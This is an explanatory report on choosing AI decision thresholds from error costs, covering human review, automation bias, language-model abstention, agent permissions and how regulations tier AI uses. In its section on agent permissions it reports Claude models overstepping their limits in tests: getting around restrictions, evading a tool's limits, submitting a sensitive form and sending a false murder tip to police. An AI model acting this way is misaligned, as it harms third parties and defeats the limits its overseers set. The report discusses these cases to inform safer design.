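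The benefit band may also contain more claims than an agency has staff to review. In the earlier example 2% of claims were fraudulent, so even an average claim falls inside the band. Reviewing all 100,000 claims would cost €5 million, not much less than the €6 million lost to fraud with no checks. An agency with too few staff should start with claims whose probability of fraud is near 57.7%, where a review saves up to €1,682, compared with €10 at 2%. Overloaded reviewers may also start to miss things, as security analysts do when they suffer from alert fatigue. If the agency has to narrow the band, it can do so by raising only the lower limit, so that a shortage of staff leads to more undetected fraud but not to more wrongly stopped payments.

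The upper limit of 98.8% is hard to use in practice. Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best results when they contain errors. The paper proposes a separate limit for each class, but an agency would still have to show that nearly all the claims above its upper limit were fraudulent. It would need about 250 such claims in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1.2%. Until it has that evidence, it should not let the software stop benefits by itself.

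### When reviewers make mistakes

Real reviewers are sometimes wrong. Let m be the share of real positives that a reviewer misses and f the share of negatives that the reviewer wrongly flags. Referral then costs

r + p × m × C_FN + (1 − p) × f × C_FP

and comparing this with the other two options gives new limits for the band:

lower limit = (r + f × C_FP) / ((1 − m) × C_FN + f × C_FP)

upper limit = ((1 − f) × C_FP − r) / ((1 − f) × C_FP + m × C_FN)

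With m and f at zero, these are the same limits as before.

A recent field study gives some idea of the values m and f can take. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European security centre six cases from the centre's own records. The analysts had their usual tools, no AI assistance and 30 minutes. Counting three unanswered cases as errors, they judged 60 of the 72 cases (83%) correctly. They recognised 19 of 24 real threats and 41 of 48 false alarms, so m was 21% and f was 15%.

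| Reviewer | Refer a workstation between | Refer a benefit between |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.15% and 25% | 1.7% and 98.8% |
| Wrong 5% of the time in each direction | 0.17% and 0.77% | 8.3% and 95% |
| As accurate as the analysts in the study | Never | 22% and 84% |

Even a small reviewer error rate removes most of the band in which a person should decide whether to block a workstation, because a missed attack is so expensive. If there is a 10% chance of an attack, a reviewer who misses 5% of attacks adds €100 to the expected cost, while blocking the machine without review has an expected cost of €36. With reviewers like those in the study, the software should block every workstation with more than a 0.2% chance of attack, without human review. Near that threshold, it would block hundreds of harmless machines for every captured one. If staff lost access to their computers that often,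 €40 would probably be too low an estimate of the cost of each block.

For benefits, a fallible reviewer is still better than none over a wide range of probabilities. By the same calculation, software should stop payments automatically when the probability of fraud is above 84%, because reviewers would release too many fraudulent payments. An agency that believes claimants have a right not to lose their income on weak evidence would reject that conclusion, and could pay for better reviewers instead.

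The last row is only an illustration. Checking benefit claims is a different job from the one the analysts did, and Moosmann and colleagues chose their six cases to vary in difficulty and do not claim that their results apply to other centres. The analysts also could not consult colleagues, as they normally would be able to. On the other hand, the formulas assume that a reviewer is equally accurate on every case, but software refers the cases that are hardest for it, and many of those may be hard for people too.

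### Right answers without good reasons

Moosmann and colleagues also asked the analysts to explain each decision. The analysts identified the real cause of the alarm in only 22 of the 60 correct decisions. In one case, harmless traffic from software developers' computers had set off the alarm. Eleven of the 12 analysts called it a false alarm, but only one could explain why. Some confirmed that the traffic had just felt normal.

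Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations, and one participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest. Many analysts complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the centre's equipment database, so the researchers concluded that the centre should present its information better.

A correct decision prevents the same loss whether or not the analyst can explain it. But intuition based on familiar cases may fail when an attacker tries something new, and a colleague who takes over the case needs to know what the first analyst found. In a benefits office, a claimant who doesn't know why the payments stopped can't easily challenge the decision. The results may understate what the analysts knew, because they had about five minutes per case and little practice in writing explanations.

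### Automation bias

When reviewers see the software's recommendation first, they may give it too much weight, a tendency called automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

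Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. In a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed such training diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors given advice without errors. Both experiments are small, and the researchers planted more errors than a good system would make. But reviewers who rarely see an error might be even less likely to notice one.

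Automation bias means that a reviewer's accuracy depends on the software's accuracy. Suppose software recommends stopping 100 people's benefits and is wrong about 20 of them. Reviewers would catch nine of the 20 errors if they caught wrong recommendations as often as the most experienced radiologists did, and four if they caught them as often as the least experienced did. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation would catch none, and the review would still cost €50.

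Many governments rely on human review. The VA's system for disability claims and Medicare's WISeR pilot both require a person to make or approve certain decisions. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in new American rules for the public sector. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies help governments justify using faulty algorithms. An agency can cite the reviewer as a safeguard, then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

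Workload is part of the problem. The Ford School's *In the Media* (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases. He proposes requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could then examine and approve the plan before the system goes into use.

This would mean measuring m and f, which few organisations do. Airports measure how well their luggage screeners work by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A benefits agency could similarly add old cases with known answers to its reviewers' queues, including some where the software's recommendation was wrong. If 100 of the added cases were fraudulent, it could estimate a miss rate of 10% to within about six percentage points. It could also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before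 they see the software's, although this takes longer and so raises r.

A low rate of disagreement between reviewers and software is not evidence that the reviews work. If staff overrule 1% of recommendations, the software may be right 99% of the time, or the staff may have stopped checking them.

### When should a language model decline to answer?

A language model can refer a question to a person by saying that it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues, who found that most benchmarks reward guessing, propose giving the model a confidence target, t, along with each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right gains on average from answering when

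p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is one point at a target of 50%, three at 75%, nine at 90% and 99 at 99%. The model should therefore answer only when it is more confident than the target.

An organisation can use the referral rule to calculate the target from its own costs. If a staff member can answer a question at a cost of r, and a wrong answer from the model costs C, the target is 1 − r / C. For a question about office supplies, r might be €5 and C €10, so the target is 50%. For a question about a drug dose, a pharmacist's answer might cost €20 and a wrong dose €10,000, so the target is 99.8%. One chatbot may receive both questions, so a single target for the whole system is a poor choice.

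Judging models by accuracy alone can favour the worse one. In a 2025 post about Kalai and colleagues' paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table's first three rows give the results, and the other rows apply the scoring rule to them.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
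| Points per 100 questions, target 50% | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, target 75% | −56 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. Yet even the newer model would have scored higher by declining every question. OpenAI did not give either model these targets, so the scores measure their default behaviour, not how well they can follow a target.

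More reasoning does not necessarily make models better at declining questions they should not answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with no definite answer, for example because they left out necessary information or contained a false assumption. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining such questions.

Results from 2026 suggest that newer models still have trouble declining when they should. In Khaitan and colleagues' study, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra rated its chance of settling each of 87 geometry conjectures at 50% or more, but it settled only nine. If each failure counts as a wrong answer, the model would score −69 points at a target of 50%. At a target of 75%, it would attempt only the 17 conjectures it was most confident about and score −35. Attempting none would score zero at both targets. Open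 conjectures are far harder than most questions at work, and a failed proof is not quite the same as a false statement, but the model's confidence was clearly no basis for deciding which ones to attempt.

Models can also answer when they have found nothing to support the answer, like the agents that dismissed security alerts after a search that returned nothing. An organisation should therefore check a model's calibration on questions from its own work before relying on a confidence target.

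### Permission for agents

An agent can make the same mistakes as a chatbot, but they may take effect before anyone sees them. The referral rule suggests that an agent should act without review only when its probability of being right is above 1 − r / C, where r is the cost of a perfect review and C is the cost of a wrong action. The table applies this rule to an agent in a benefits office, using invented costs and a €50 review.

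| Action | Cost if wrong | Probability needed to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a claimant's record | €1 | Any |
| Send a reminder letter | €10 | Any |
| Hold a payment for one day | €200 | 75% |
| Stop a benefit | €4,100 | 98.8% |
| Stop 10,000 benefits under a new rule | €41 million | 99.9999% |

Reversibility, meaning how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo an error, explains the difference between holding a payment and stopping a benefit. The agency can release a held payment the next morning, but it may not be able to undo an eviction caused by a stopped benefit. Reach, the number of people or systems an action affects, explains the last row. No test could establish a probability of 99.9999%, so such an action should always require a person's approval, and the agency should try it on a few claims first.

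An organisation can often reduce the harm from a wrong action more easily than it can improve the agent. A bank might delay outgoing transfers for an hour so that staff can cancel mistaken ones. An agent that moves files to a recycling folder does less harm when it is wrong than one that deletes them. Such changes let the agent do more without supervision.

Someone must still notice the mistake in time to undo it. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites without anyone intending them to. The report describes Claude running commands through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on data and evading the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the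 real-world impact to be minimal in the cases it had found so far.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than 11 weeks later. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it reached almost nobody. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person, with nobody able to correct it for weeks.

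*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the instructions for that test barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Listing permitted actions is safer than listing prohibited ones, because any action that nobody thought of is then forbidden by default.

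However, instructions alone may not be enough. Anthropic classed most of the behaviour it reported as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. An agent like this may also work around an instruction to ask for approval. Organisations should therefore enforce limits outside the model, for example by giving the agent an account that can read claims but can't change them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports that Anthropic similarly cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, and will keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

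### Loosening review in stages

An organisation rarely knows a new system's error rate, so it can start by reviewing every decision and review fewer as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this in a one-year pilot, begun in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe topical acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, doctors check only a weekly sample.

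The choice of treatment makes this more reasonable. A patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates the skin, though some mistakes could be harmful because some acne creams are not recommended in pregnancy. The company also has a financial reason to avoid errors, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids it from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system.

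One hundred patients are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake with 1% of patients, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no such mistakes in the first 100, but less than a 1% chance in 500. After 100 patients with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500, that limit falls to about 0.6%.

How many patients the system must handle without an error before a doctor stops reviewing every case depends on the harm an error does. Suppose a doctor's review costs $30 and catches every error. If the average error does $1,000 of harm, reviewing every patient is worthwhile only while the error rate is above 3%, so 100 patients without an error would be enough to justify stopping. If the average error does $5,000 of harm, the break-even rate is 0.6%, and it would take 500 patients without an error.

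Utah's earlier pilot, with a company called Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. It is less risky in that a licensed professional has already chosen the drug, but a mistake can be much more dangerous than the wrong acne cream. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the pilot samples about 10%. If a wrong renewal did $50,000 of harm on average, a $30 review would pay for itself at any error rate above 0.06%. To show that the rate was below that, the pilot would need about 5,000 renewals without an error, 20 times the 250 it reviews before the AI acts alone.

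In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that they strongly recommended suspending it. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and launched the acne pilot less than six months later.

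Checking samples after the early stages cannot prevent most errors, because nobody looks at the other cases. Its main use is to detect a change, such as a software update that makes the system worse. If doctors checked ten prescriptions a week and the rate of serious errors jumped to 5%, they would have a 40% chance of seeing one in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks. Until then, the system would keep making errors at the higher rate, so a larger sample is worthwhile when errors are hard to undo.

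## How do laws and standards sort AI uses by the harm an error can do?

Most laws sort AI systems by the kind of decision they affect. Systems that affect benefits, jobs, credit or medical care are usually in the high-risk tiers, while network security systems usually aren't. High-risk systems are subject to requirements such as testing, documentation and human oversight. But the tier seldom determines whether a false positive or a false negative is worse, so an organisation can follow every rule and still use the wrong decision threshold.

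### The European Union's list

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and, among the uses it allows, places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need independent safety checks under EU law. Others are high-risk because their intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The annex includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. It also includes systems that filter job applications, assess people's creditworthiness, or price life and health insurance.

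Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm because it has only a minor role. Such a system might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for departures from past decisions, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their finances, reliability or behaviour. A fraud score for a benefit claimant is almost certainly profiling.

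Suppliers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept both duties but shortened the registration form.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to identify reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable". The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is close to expected harm. Providers must also test the system against thresholds they set in advance. The Act doesn't define "acceptable", and legal scholars disagree about whether a provider may weigh the cost of a safeguard against the harm it would prevent.

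Under Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, though the Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, adding a reviewer does not move a system to a lower tier.

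#### Cybersecurity and fraud

The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies. But components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, according to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles.

The entry on credit has an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the Commission reads this exception narrowly, so fraud detection must be the system's main purpose. The exception doesn't cover checks for money laundering, although those usually fall outside the credit entry. Another law firm, William Fry, points out that the entry on life and health insurance has no such exception. An insurer's pricing system therefore stays high-risk even if it also helps detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system.

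#### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For products and their safety components, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Many existing systems will have longer to comply. A hiring tool already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarified that the exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so a supplier could keep selling an unchanged tool to new customers for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. A benefit-screening tool that an agency introduces in 2026 could therefore run for more than three years before it has to comply.

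### American federal agencies

The White House budget office sets the rule for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The office defines AI as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, their access to services, jobs or credit, their health and safety, or critical infrastructure.

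The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume are high-impact, including decisions about benefits, penalties in benefit programmes, the detection of fraud against government services, and the allocation of care in public insurance. The last of these seems to describe Medicare's WISeR pilot. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing.

High-impact AI requires seven minimum practices. An agency must:

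- test the system before using it
- write an impact assessment, which a colleague who did not help develop the system reviews
- monitor the system's performance
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices or stop using the AI. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work, and small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so it gives no one grounds to sue an agency that ignores it.

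The impact assessment must cover the agency's direct costs and expected savings, and describe possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Vought does not ask for an estimate of what a person loses when a decision about them is wrong. The agency in the earlier benefit example could therefore report that its software saved €4.3 million without estimating the €19.6 million that claimants lost.

The memorandum does not cover software that follows only rules written by people, and the EU's definition of AI has a similar limit. Michigan's fraud system and Australia's Robodebt both followed fixed rules, so a government could repeat either one without using anything that counts as AI under these two texts. Other laws would still apply, such as the EU's restrictions on fully automated decisions about people.

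### Canada's score

Canadian federal departments score each system instead of checking it against a list. They must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk answers can add up to 169 points, and the percentage of that maximum a system scores determines its impact level.

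| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26% to 50% |
| III | High | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76% to 100% |

Departments must do more at higher levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains the rules, which require expert review of the system from Level II upward. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

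In an earlier version of the tool, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat distinguished the levels by reversibility and duration. Decisions at the lowest level were "reversible and brief", and those at the highest were "irreversible and perpetual". This was close to the method of estimating an error's harm from the same two factors. The current version, dated May 2026, still includes questions about both, but among many others. The questions about impact are worth 52 points in total, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II.

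Safeguards can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A system with 90 risk points (53%) would drop to 76.5 points (45%), which would move it from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score if nobody knows the answer to a question. This rule is harder to defend, because a department that has never studied how long its errors last could get a lower score than one that has studied them and found that they last for months.

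Canada's rules are broader than the other two in some ways. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they cover software that follows fixed rules as well as machine learning, unless the software only performs calculations or applies clear criteria from the law. They also cover software that merely assists an official, and pilots that affect real clients. But they exclude some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's child benefit, so they might not cover a Canadian version of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal.

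The Canadian government amended the directive behind these rules on 24 June 2025, partly to improve testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed that departments test systems for accuracy as well as bias, and record complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which staff overruled the software. Those records would help a department estimate how often its system is wrong.

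### Two tools under three sets of rules

Suppose a public agency has two AI tools. The first flags suspicious network connections for a security analyst. The second assigns each benefit claimant a fraud score, which staff use to decide whether to stop a payment.

| | Network alert tool | Benefit-fraud flag |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk if its only purpose is cybersecurity | High-risk, with duties from December 2027, or by August 2030 for an existing public system |
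| US memorandum | Not presumed high-impact | Presumed high-impact if a federal agency uses it |
| Canadian directive | Normally outside the rules, because it makes no decision about a client | Covered, at a level that depends on its score |

All three treat the benefit flag more strictly. This makes sense if false positives are the main concern, but less sense for false negatives, because a missed intrusion can do far more harm than a missed case of benefit fraud.

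The EU's exception for financial fraud applies only to the entry on credit, so it doesn't cover software that flags benefit claims. Software like the fraud detection that Thomson Reuters sold to California's unemployment agency would therefore be high-risk in a European benefits office, but usually not in a bank that uses it to freeze suspicious card payments. This matches the greater harm that an error can do in the benefits office. In the United States, the memorandum binds only federal agencies, but the states run unemployment insurance, so it would not have applied to the systems in California or Michigan.

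The network tool's tier can change with its use. If the tool controls who can log in to a benefits website, a US agency must presume it is high-impact, because a false positive could lock out an honest claimant. The Government of Canada counts a decision to investigate someone's conduct as an administrative decision, and its rules protect federal employees too, so a tool that flags staff as possible insider threats could be covered.

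EU law is less clear if the software can shut down equipment at a water plant. Under the 2026 amendment, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but the older recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A court would probably give the amendment more weight, since recitals only help to interpret the law.

### Private companies and banks

California regulates how private companies use automated technology to make "significant decisions" about people, which are decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care. From 1 January 2027, companies must notify people before using the technology this way, explain its decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

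The rule applies only if the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A company can avoid it by using a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Companies and agencies can't avoid the EU, US and Canadian rules simply by adding a reviewer. That approach is safer because automation bias can affect even reviewers with all the knowledge and authority they need.

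Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks that use approved internal models for their capital requirements to rank all their models by materiality and complexity. A model's materiality is how much depends on it. This is partly a matter of size, such as the amount of money or number of customers involved, and partly of how important the model is to business decisions and the bank's finances.

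Ranking models by materiality comes closer to measuring harm than the EU's list does, but it mainly covers harm to the bank itself. That is reasonable for a supervisor whose job is to keep banks solvent. But a model that wrongly refuses loans to 500 small businesses could ruin some of them while barely affecting a large bank's profits. A bank that used its materiality ranking to decide where errors matter most would leave out much of the harm to others.

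### Voluntary standards

The main voluntary standards ask more directly about the size of harm.

| Standard | Purpose | What it asks about harm |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023) | General guidance for any organisation | The likelihood and magnitude of each impact, and the costs of errors, including those that are not financial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for an AI management system, against which an organisation can seek certification | The consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and how likely they are |
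| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on managing AI risks, based on a general risk standard | The consequences and likelihood of each risk, compared with limits the organisation has set |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Guidance on assessing an AI system's impact | The benefits and harms to people and society, including from foreseeable misuse |

NIST's framework also recommends considering false positive and false negative rates when measuring accuracy. An organisation that followed the framework carefully would have most of what it needs to calculate a threshold. In 2024, NIST added a companion document on the risks of generative AI.

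None of these standards sets a scale for comparing harms. A company could class the loss of a month's income as "minor", apply that label consistently and still meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. Certification is therefore evidence that a company has a process for managing risk. A customer who wants to know whether the company has judged the risks sensibly should ask to see its scale.

### Which error do the rules prefer?

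The AI rules seldom specify a cost ratio. In the earlier example, the benefits agency's threshold was 3.2% when it counted only its own costs and 58% when it counted everyone's. Under the EU and US rules, the software would be in the same tier at either threshold. The EU's requirement to choose thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose" might rule out the 3.2% threshold, but the agency could reply that the purpose is to catch fraud.

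American constitutional law has an older test that focuses on one kind of error. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. It considered three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk
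- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard

This is close to the rule for referring a case to a person. If a wrongful stop costs a claimant €4,000, a €50 review is worthwhile when it prevents a wrongful stop in more than one case in 80. The Court weighed the same factors, though it did not write a formula or require judges to put a price on each one.

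The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability benefits, unlike welfare payments, did not depend on financial need, and that the government would repay anyone who later won. It also thought that medical reports made errors less likely. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before the government could stop welfare payments, because people who depended on them might have nothing else to live on. Both cases concerned the risk of wrongly stopping someone's benefits, but the Court required different safeguards because it thought the harm was different.

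The case also shows how easily a court can underestimate that harm. In his dissent, Justice William Brennan noted that the Eldridges lost their home and furniture after the benefits stopped, and that the whole family had to sleep in one bed. Repaying the missing money would not have reversed these harms.

The parties also disagreed about the error rate, because they counted different decisions. The share that officials reversed ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, and the higher figure covered only decisions that people had appealed. Medicare Advantage's appeal figures are hard to interpret for the same reason.

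*Mathews* applies to government decisions, so it does not bind private employers or banks. It also concerns procedures, such as hearings and notices, so a court applying it might require human review without ruling on the software's threshold. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the test reduces fairness to a calculation and gives too little weight to people's dignity. Some people object to putting a figure on the harm of a false accusation for much the same reason.

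### What a category can miss

A list of uses works badly when people use a tool in ways its supplier did not intend. A program that summarises documents is harmless in most offices and appears on no high-risk list. In a benefits office, the same program might leave out the one payslip that explains a claimant's income, and an official who reads only the summary might stop the payment. The supplier would probably describe the program as a general office tool, while the agency might see its use as preparatory work, exempt under Article 6(3).

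The AI Act partly deals with this. An organisation that makes a tool high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then help, for example by handing over technical documents and explaining known ways the tool fails. But under the 2026 amendment, the supplier doesn't have to help if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The agency could then be responsible for a system it doesn't fully understand.

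Tiers based on individual decisions can also miss harm that is large only in total. Software meant solely to detect attacks like the one on Jaguar Land Rover would not be high-risk under the AI Act, however much such attacks cost the country. Other EU laws do regulate network security, by requiring important organisations to manage cyber risks and by setting security requirements for digital products. But a manager would be seriously mistaken to read "not high-risk" as "low-stakes", because the label describes only the tool's status under the AI Act.

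### The case for categories

Checking an AI tool against a list of categories is cheaper than fully estimating the harm its errors could do. Suppose a government has 1,000 AI tools, and each check costs €500, while each full estimate takes €20,000 of staff time. The checks would cost €500,000 in total and the estimates €20 million. Estimating every tool is worthwhile only if it prevents, on average, at least €19,500 more harm per tool than the list does. That is likely for a tool that screens benefit claims and unlikely for a spam filter, so a sensible government would use the list to decide which tools get a full estimate.

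The legal economist Louis Kaplow made a more general version of this argument in 1992. Precise rules take more work to write than vague standards but less to apply, so they are better for situations that come up often. Article 7 of the AI Act works roughly this way. Before the Commission adds a use to Annex III, it must consider factors such as how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. A company that uses Annex III doesn't have to repeat that work.

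Categories are also hard to manipulate. An organisation that had to estimate the harm from its own errors would have a reason to choose low figures. The benefits agency, for example, could leave out the claimants' losses. Under a list of high-risk uses, a system that decides who keeps a benefit is high-risk whatever the agency estimates.

Rules based on what a system does can still be gamed in borderline cases. A supplier can describe a system as preparatory, and an agency can argue that a score was not a "principal basis" for its decision. But an auditor can check these claims by watching staff use the system, which is much easier than checking an estimate of the harm to a family that lost its income.

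The US memorandum combines the two approaches. An agency must presume that a listed use is high-impact, and if it decides otherwise, it must publish a summary of its reasons, as far as the law and government policy allow. It must also apply the general definition to uses that are not on the list, so a dangerous use that nobody thought to list can still count as high-impact, provided the agency looks for it.

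## How can error costs be built into an organisation's risk process?

An organisation can record error costs in its risk register, which lists its risks with an owner and controls for each. For every AI tool, the register should state what each kind of error costs, who bears that cost and what threshold follows from these costs. Calculating the threshold is quick, but agreeing on the costs takes longer, and someone then has to notice when they are out of date.

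### From a list of tools to a register

The process has eight steps:

1. List each use of AI by the decision it affects. "Language model" is not a use, but "choosing which benefit claims staff check" is.
2. Write down both errors for each use and who suffers from them, including people outside the organisation.
3. Agree a cost ratio, with a range.
4. Calculate the threshold and the band of cases that should go to a person.
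5. Choose controls that make errors rarer, shorter or easier to undo.
6. Name one owner, who has the authority to change the threshold or turn the tool off.
7. Monitor what the errors cost.
8. Set triggers, which are events that require the owner to review the entry straight away.

Many public bodies would struggle with the first step. Gliddon's *NSW Audit Office finds agency legacy system cybersecurity risk* (2026) reports that the audit office of New South Wales examined 26 of the Australian state's largest agencies and found that many did not consistently register their uses of AI. Others know which AI systems they use but have not fully assessed them. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that the state's transport department had not done a dedicated ethical risk assessment for its cameras that look for drivers using phones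 or not wearing seatbelts, although its ordinary risk process had identified some of the ethical risks. An organisation with little time can start with the uses that the law classes as high-risk, then add others whose errors could be expensive, such as network security.

The table shows two completed entries for an invented public authority, using figures from earlier sections. In a real register each entry would be a row, but here they are side by side to make them easier to read.

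| | Network alert tool | Benefit-fraud flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | 500 (range 500 to 1,750) | 10 for a check while payments continue (range 4.3 to 15); 0.73 for stopping payments (range 0.37 to 2) |
| Threshold | 0.2%; analysts review cases from 0.15% to 25%, and the software isolates a workstation above that | 9.1% for a check; 57.7% for stopping payments, which only a person may do |
| Bearer of cost | The authority for false alarms; residents and partner organisations too for missed attacks | Mostly honest claimants for false flags; taxpayers for missed fraud |
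| Reversibility | Staff can reconnect a workstation in minutes but can't recover stolen data | Staff can restart payments but may be unable to undo an eviction |
| Time to discovery | Minutes for a false alarm; unknown for a missed attack | Eight weeks for a wrongly stopped payment, or never if nobody complains; often never for missed fraud |
| Control | Automatic isolation for ordinary workstations only, with an hourly limit | Payments continue during checks; staff audit a random sample each month |
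| Owner | Head of security operations | Director of benefits |
| Trigger | A software update, a new permission, or an attack that outsiders notice first | A change in the fraud rate, a new model, or a proposal to stop payments automatically |

The benefit tool needs two ratios because stopping someone's payments does far more harm than checking their claim. The 9.1% threshold for a check is higher than the 1.7% in the referral example because it includes the claimant's time and worry. If the authority requires stronger evidence before it stops a payment, it should enter that standard in place of the 57.7% threshold.

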